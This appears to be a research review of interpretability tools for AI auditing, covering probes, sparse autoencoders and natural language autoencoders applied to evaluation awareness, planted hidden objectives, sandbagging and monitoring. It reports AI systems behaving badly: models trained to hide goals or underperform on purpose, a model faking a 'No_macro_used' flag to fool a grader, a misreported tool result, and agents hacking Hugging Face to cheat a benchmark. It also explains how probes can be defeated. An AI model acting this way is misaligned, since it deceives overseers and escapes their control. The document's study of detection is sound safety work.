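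This is good evidence against codes that depend on wording, but weaker evidence against codes that depend on meaning. A false statement such as "the model thinks a real user is asking" keeps its meaning when faithfully translated into French, so the reconstructor could still decode it. Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial scenarios where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements.

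To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on that verbalizer's explanations. In the parts of the explanations that carried a code, the share of statements that mattered to the reconstruction dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Nobody has shown that NLAs for large models use such codes, but swapping the reconstructor would be a better test for them than paraphrasing.

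Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a probe can still read chosen facts from it, then use the probe to check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. On the small model Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But this method requires changing the model under study and deciding in advance which facts to check.

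Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is some reason to think the themes are present in the activations. The agreement doesn't extend to details, because NLA claims are often more specific than the broad concepts SAE features capture. The methods could also agree because both describe the text, which SAE features can do even in random networks.

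The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of usefulness, in which another model used NLA explanations to answer questions about the text or predict the target's behaviour. Scores rose during training, though only from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6's NLA on one classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tasks, and they use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another.

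### Editing an explanation

The best evidence that explanations reflect more than the text comes from editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Earlier work on a smaller Claude model had found the same kind of planning using other methods.

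The researchers changed the explanation so that it described a mouse, with "house" for "habit" and "cheese" for "carrots". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two activations:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

AR is the reconstructor. They scaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When Δ was scaled up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

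The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty. Adding the resulting difference to a single token's activation made odd numbers more frequent, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. The edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number, so the model had to use the information about the penalty to make that choice.

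Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's "latent belief about the situation". Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added direction may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. The edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment reliably on Anthropic's public service.

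These edits also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence about penalties into a direction that affects the target model, but it might have done so even if the verbalizer had never mentioned rewards. A useful control would make the same edit in a false explanation of the same activation, or in one written for an unrelated text. If that changed the model's answers just as much, the edit's success would not be evidence that the original explanation was accurate.

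### From claims about the text to claims about beliefs

The evidence for NLAs best supports the first of the four claims about evaluation awareness, that the information is present, and it does so mainly for broad themes. The rhyme and reward experiments add evidence that some of the information in explanations can affect what the model does. They don't identify a mechanism, because an NLA reads a single layer and doesn't trace how one activation leads to another.

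NLAs also seem to be poor at identifying causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from open models and tested which changes to a prompt removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed its inputs a and b. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such changes. It did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

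An explanation that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model did not recognise a test. With an FVE of 0.6–0.8, the reconstruction misses between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations, and the recognition could be in the missing part or at another layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, into words.

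Evaluators most want claims about a model's beliefs, but researchers can't check these the way they check claims about the text. If an explanation mentions a Korean king, anyone can look for him in the passage, but there is nothing to look up if it says the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on false claims cover only claims about the text. The 64% figure for themes therefore doesn't estimate how often claims about beliefs are true, and that rate could be higher or lower.

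They advise readers to look for recurring themes, trust claims more when they appear at several tokens, and confirm them by other methods. Claims about the text were more likely to be true when they recurred. But neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so a verbalizer that infers "this is a test" from the style of a prompt may infer it again at the next ten tokens. Šekrst and Geld point out that confirming claims independently works best for ordinary behaviour, where other tests exist. For hidden beliefs and aims in a deployed model, there may be none. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, also concedes that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify, although it introduces the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

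NLAs aren't asked leading questions, so an unprompted mention of testing from an NLA is more informative than a "yes" from an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to draw its own conclusions than a model that can read the whole transcript. That is plausible, but they describe it as speculation, and their NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, reports in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that the method's outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

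Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently. For evaluation awareness, researchers would need prompts that the target would classify as real use but the verbalizer would classify as a test if it could read them. If the verbalizer described the target as suspecting a test, that suspicion would come from the verbalizer. Such prompts are especially hard to find for an NLA, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and is likely to recognise the same tests.

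## Can these tools find a property that researchers planted?

Researchers can't score a tool that claims to detect whether an ordinary model suspects it is being tested, because they have no ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. They can get ground truth by building a model with a property they choose, and then ask someone who doesn't know about the property to find it.

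In the most controlled tests, researchers choose the whole mechanism. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Researchers know where the compiler put each step, so they can check whether a circuit-discovery method finds it. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, contains small transformers that are closer to ordinary networks because they are trained. Their training makes interchange interventions give the results that a chosen algorithm predicts. This may favour methods that use the same kind of intervention, and the algorithms are far simpler than whatever a language model does when it recognises a test.

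A large language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw is called a model organism. The researchers choose the behaviour, but they can't dictate the mechanism behind it and don't know what it is. Model organisms are therefore better for testing whether a tool can detect a tendency than for testing claims about mechanism.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which is a model that scores responses during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly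 share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. Since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show which of the two mattered.

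Anyone could learn a lot from the data by searching it for "reward model", which would turn up the Oxford study. Even the evidence from internals depended partly on the data. The teams' sparse autoencoder (SAE) had been trained on the invented documents. In later tests, automated auditors succeeded with such an SAE but failed with one that had not been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the SAE was just a complicated way to search the training data.

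Those automated auditors come from Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that data search and interpretability were both key to winning. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar model.

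The model's outputs did contain clues, even though the fourth team failed. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a technique from the original study in which the model continues a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. Reward-model biases came up in 11.4% of these continuations, so 20 independent attempts would have had a 91% chance of producing at least one mention. On their own copy of the model organism, the technique worked at first but failed after they trained the copy to resist confessing.

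They then looked inside this copy with an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents, and found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. This is some evidence that an SAE can help even if it wasn't trained on the relevant data. But in the original model the feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't know.

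### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English, on an automated version of the game. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon.

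Agents could win by using only an NLA and talking to the target, without searching the training data, even though the NLA was trained on generic text. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. An SAE trained on generic text didn't reliably help in either setting. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

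The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It might have decoded only a chocolate omelette from the activation and added "known reward model bias" from its own training. That would still count as a success in this game, because what the copy learned is evidence of what the target learned. It would not show that this knowledge made the target add chocolate. Running the same verbalizer on a model that had not learned about the study would help to show whether the phrase came from the activation or from the verbalizer's training.

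The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier work to guide the choice of layer and might have to train NLAs on several.

Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which avoids training a second network. They used this to find trained behaviours from the weights of several kinds of model organism, including some with backdoors and others that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. The comparison requires a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, which may not exist for a tendency that developed gradually.

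### Are internals better than more questions?

An auditor who succeeds with an internal tool might have done just as well by questioning the model more skilfully. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests this by comparing each white-box method with a black-box one that has the same budget and the same record of the model's answers. It also varies whether the model explains its behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Internal tools are therefore most likely to be worth using when a model's explanations are missing or false.

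*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if at least one was correct.

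With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each of them, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the target. White-box tools helped on only one of the four types of model:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
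| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Tools can also mislead the agent. Steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

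The best black-box tool also benefited from how the researchers planted the behaviours. It prompts the target to continue pieces of raw text, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, because it was asking for the kind of text that contained the answer. It was much less useful on models that had learned from conversations.

Internal tools did produce some good leads. In one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools. The SAE features pointed to AI governance. In another case, a model cheated on coding tests, and SAE features about programming competitions hinted at this, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have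 followed up that lead.

Whether a tool helps can depend on the type of bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. All three of its white-box tools helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding age bias.

### A game the auditors lost

Every model in AuditBench has a planted property, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, included models that did not sandbag, or underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, although the team had given some of them odd habits to cause false alarms. A second team had to work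 out which models sandbagged.

The second team spent 160 person-hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three honest models as underperforming. One of the honest models was a copy of the team's honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and found its failures suspicious. A computational null is useful only if researchers judge it by the same standard as the model under study.

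The probes were more informative than the transcripts, but still not reliable. These deception probes, trained on role-play, gave high scores across many tests to Cedar, the underperforming model that the team missed. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when it had the password. But the probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the first team had planted in one honest model and in Oak, the other underperforming model, to trigger the probes. Oak's scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password. Another honest model looked suspicious because the team had calibrated its probe on too few ordinary conversations.

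The team therefore had correct evidence about Cedar but no good reason to trust it. They had checked the probes by telling models to underperform and seeing whether the scores rose. This check rightly led them to disregard the probe on Oak, but it couldn't show that a high score meant deliberate underperformance rather than some other unusual feature of the text.

In a second phase the team could train the models, and it identified Cedar because a single worked example greatly improved Cedar's results. The team still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten model organisms, including five from a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. But the game shows that simple probes can fail when somebody tries to defeat them.

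### Does planting leave its own trace?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted traits may be easier to find than traits that arise in ordinary training. Developers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a small, unusual set of texts. This training may leave a trace throughout the model's activations, and a tool could detect the trace instead of the behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same quirks in different ways. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they trained several models and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from how they planted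 it.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly. The rate fell to 16.3% in distilled models, which the researchers trained on ordinary responses written by the first models. It was 10.8% when they worked the quirk into a model's normal training, which is the most realistic method. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise.

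Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model is harder to interpret because it is never trained on the unnatural texts that gave its teacher the quirk. If so, tools succeed on standard model organisms partly because of how the quirks were planted. The researchers also mixed unrelated data into the training to make it more realistic, but this did not consistently make quirks harder to find. The oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

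These models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were harmless. The oracles also read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. That is a fair test when an auditor doesn't know what to look for, but it could underestimate how easy a quirk is to detect when the model is acting on it. For example, a tool for detecting evaluation awareness would normally read activations while the model is being evaluated.

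Planting can also make a trait harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal its plan in its reasoning. In their practice game, the models had learned to underperform from instructions instead of by imitating a weaker model. The auditors caught one of the two underperforming models from transcripts alone and made no false accusations.

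There is little evidence on whether these tools can find traits that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools didn't help predict what would change models' naturally occurring behaviours, and they say it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over. Their task was to find the cause of a known behaviour rather than discover a hidden one, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from studies of planted traits.

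### A lead or an all-clear

An auditor can use an unreliable tool to look for leads, because they can check each one. If an SAE points to AI regulation, the auditor can ask the model about regulation, and a false lead only wastes time. When the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no lead to check, so the conclusion that the model lacks the property depends on how often the tool misses properties that are present.

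Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench. The auditor uses the best tool, which finds such behaviours 58% of the time, and we generously assume that it never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance is now

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest models in AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. If a model had a 10% chance of having a property, failing to find it at that success rate would lower the chance only to about 8%.

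Auditors have done better with models that weren't trained to conceal their behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three such models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. But this result is compatible with a fairly low detection rate, since an auditor who catches 37% of such saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

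The evidence from planted properties is worse for evaluation awareness, since none of the internal tools that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably recover the label they had planted. Nobody knows how often these tools detect evaluation awareness that arises in ordinary training, so an auditor who finds none can't calculate how much less likely that makes it.

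## What have internal readings added to safety evaluations of deployed models?

Developers also use internal readings on models they later release, where nobody has planted a property or knows the right answer. Evaluation awareness is the main case, because it can change the result of a safety test. The Decoder describes a joint study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models out of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and also found signs that the models recognised the tests. As OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains, such training may remove scheming or teach the model to hide it better. A model that recognises its tests could behave well in them either way, so we can't tell from a lower rate of scheming which has happened.

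### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions. The model took none, but in more than 80 of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected it was being tested. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the experiment from the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each model.

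The researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. Steering away from some of them also led it to begin taking misaligned actions, in up to 8–9% of cases, although the rate stayed between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

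The random directions make it unlikely that the model misbehaved just because steering had damaged it, but they don't rule out side effects specific to the chosen directions. For example, steering from "fictional" towards "real" might also change how the model judges the stakes. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Zero failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so some of the steered settings may not have changed anything. The 8–9% figure is the highest of many results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect.

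Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles, and doesn't take the result as a sign of scheming. That may be right, but a scheming model would also behave worse once it stopped recognising tests, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

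Steering corrected the evaluation's score. With only the original test, evaluators would have estimated a misbehaviour rate of zero and an improvement of 11 percentage points over the predecessor. With steering, that improvement could be as small as two or three points. The work needed no dictionary of features or account of the mechanism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind presents it as an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

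### Looking for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 wrote down its suspicions, so the researchers knew there was something to suppress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't write down. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript of this test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

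To measure how common this was, they did the following for each transcript:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its calls to tools.
2. The NLA wrote an explanation of the activation at each token.
3. A language model graded each explanation for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.
4. If at least one of the 50 explanations showed such signs, the whole transcript counted as aware.

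The hardest part was designing a grader that could distinguish references to a benchmark from descriptions of the task's format or subject. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the grader has 50 chances to make a mistake on each transcript. If it wrongly passed 1% of explanations, and its errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts with no awareness would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With an error rate of 0.1%, about 5% would. A sample of 186 is too small to distinguish those two error rates.

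Real traffic is a better check. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers also tested ordinary user traffic, and traffic that Anthropic's systems had marked as harmful or as an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. The marked traffic is a harder comparison because it can look like a safety test. The method's flagging rates on real traffic were low but not zero.

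The researchers ran the method on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The rate of awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned being tested. The rate of written suspicion was above 5% only on the blackmail test. The researchers treat the rate for Claude Code, 4% (2 out of 50), as an approximate noise floor. But that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored 8% might not differ from ordinary use.

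Comparing tests with real traffic was the first of three ways in which the researchers varied how likely Opus 4.6 should be to think it was being tested:

| Comparison | What the researchers changed | What happened to measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real traffic | The source of the transcripts | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and 4% on Claude Code |
| Steering | They added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" on six evaluations | It rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, on all six |
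| Realistic prompts | Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests | It fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise |

The steering direction came from comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matched prompt that didn't. The researchers applied it at every layer, at a tenth of the typical activation length. They also reanalysed transcripts from the model's pre-release audit, which had used different strengths of negative steering on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, even without steering. On the other three, both measured and written awareness fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

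In one of the rewritten prompts, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The researchers left the system prompts unchanged because many of the tests depend on the tools described there. Some signs of a test may therefore have remained.

### Does the measure track a belief?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what Opus 4.6 believes, so they argue that a measure of its belief should rise and fall under these three manipulations, and that theirs does. They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. But these results support a claim about belief only to the extent that other explanations predict different results.

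Another explanation is that the measure reflects how much the text resembles a test. That would account for both the difference between tests and real traffic and the lower rates on realistic prompts, because the text itself changed in both cases. The graded examples make this a serious possibility. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness but didn't count "Indian chemistry exam format". Only the first names a benchmark (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can also recognize GPQA questions and may have supplied the name itself.

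The effect of steering is harder to explain this way, because the added direction isn't in the prompt. But the researchers added it at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the NLA may simply have described what they added rather than anything the model computed from it. A stricter test would steer the model only while it processes the prompt, then take the NLA's readings from the model's response. Any awareness described in those readings would have to come from the model's own processing of the earlier change.

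The text-based explanation is also easy to test. Researchers could give a language model the same transcripts up to each sampled token, ask it to write explanations without activations, and pass these to the same grader. If the rates changed in the same way, comparing tests with real traffic and original prompts with realistic ones would provide little evidence about belief.

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA found this suspicion less often than it appeared in the text. Sampling explains part of the gap, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens. If 1% of a response is about being tested, 50 random tokens will miss that part about 60% of the time. But even tokens right next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't express it. If the NLA can miss a suspicion the model is writing down, finding none is weak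 evidence that the model has no unwritten suspicions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They also describe the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens as arbitrary. They still prefer the measure to asking the model afterwards, partly because a deceptive model could lie.

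In the seven evaluations where the model didn't write that it suspected a test, the readings are a reason not to treat its silence as evidence that it believed the use was real. Evaluators can't use the readings to adjust the results, because this study measured the model's awareness of being tested and not how that awareness changed its behaviour. Researchers measured that effect in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment by suppressing the awareness.

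### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Auditors at Anthropic have also used NLAs to explain strange behaviour. They could then check some of the explanations against other evidence.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, NLA explanations suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't just naming languages at random.

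The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They had formed a new hypothesis from the readings, and the evidence for it didn't depend on the NLA. To confirm that those examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to train the model without them.

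NLAs helped trace a second oddity to the training data. Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out that an answer was 24, then repeatedly give it as 48. In this case the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the readings helped them investigate.

Another case looked like deception. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

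The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and the model's final answer drew more strongly on this earlier result than on the tool's. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is good evidence for the early calculation. A behavioural test could add to this evidence by giving the model problems that are too hard for it to solve without the tool. If the model relies on its own answer in the original case, it should report the tool's result in these.

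There is less evidence about the model's intentions. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. So the readings changed the conclusion from possible deception to reliance on an earlier answer. But this conclusion depends partly on the output not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and in the blackmail test the output did not mention a suspicion even next to the text that stated it.

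A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview has the weakest corroboration. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code that set "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA explanations described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating this line as a way to mislead the grader. None of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

Anyone reading the code could see both the macro and the false statement and might guess that the model was trying to fool a grader, and a verbalizer might make the same guess. The follow-up experiment, in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones, used Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos Preview. It supports the general idea that a model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but it can't confirm why Mythos Preview wrote that line. The reading of Mythos Preview therefore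 suggested why the model misbehaved, but the misbehavior was already visible in the code.

### From audits to monitoring

A monitor has to cover a huge number of transcripts, so it can't spend hours on each one as an auditor can. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so explaining even the 50 tokens sampled per transcript in the Opus 4.6 study takes about 25,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

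Probes are much cheaper, because the model has already computed the activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* puts their added cost close to zero, whereas a language-model monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the running cost. It also reports that combining probes with such monitors can reduce both errors and costs. But that work is about misuse by people, which may be easier to recognise than a model's own misconduct.

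OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic. Activation probes are "layer 0", and the next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

Suppose a company monitors a million runs, 100 of which involve misconduct, and a reviewer checks only the runs that a probe flags. If the probe catches 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, the reviewer gets 80 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 1% of all the runs, and the reviewer can correct the false alarms, but even a perfect reviewer can't catch the 20 bad runs that the probe missed. The company can estimate how many bad runs the probe misses by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs, though misconduct this rare would require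 a very large sample.

In such a system, an internal reading changes which runs get attention, and the system's later layers are used to determine what happened. Besides monitoring, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers other ways OpenAI measures alignment, including adversarial auditing and fixed sets of tests, and it discusses evaluation awareness in connection with the tests.

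Anthropic expects to need internal monitoring more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on verbalizers, which are tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits how often verbalizers make false claims.

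Internal tools would also be harder to check if models wrote down less of their reasoning. In the blackmail test, researchers could tell that the NLA had missed some of Opus 4.6's suspicions only because the model had sometimes written them down. Without such writing, researchers would lose one of the few independent records they can compare a reading with.

### What investigators examined after real incidents

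In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company found these incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, and that it didn't discover one of them, which happened in January, until August. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

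This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since the models had reason to treat real systems as part of a test. A high reading on a probe for "this is a test" would have been a poor warning sign, because we would expect one from any model that has just been told it is in a simulation, whether or not it later detects signs that the systems are real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Transcripts can establish what the models did and what evidence they had, but how they weighed that evidence is partly a question about their internals. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has invested heavily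 in them. Lindsey cites this assessment and a separate one about an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Internal analysis therefore helped explain incidents, although the transcript search found the four cybersecurity incidents.

Investigators of a larger incident seem not to have analysed the models' internals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the evaluation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

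*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports an investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. They relied heavily on AI to read all this, and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

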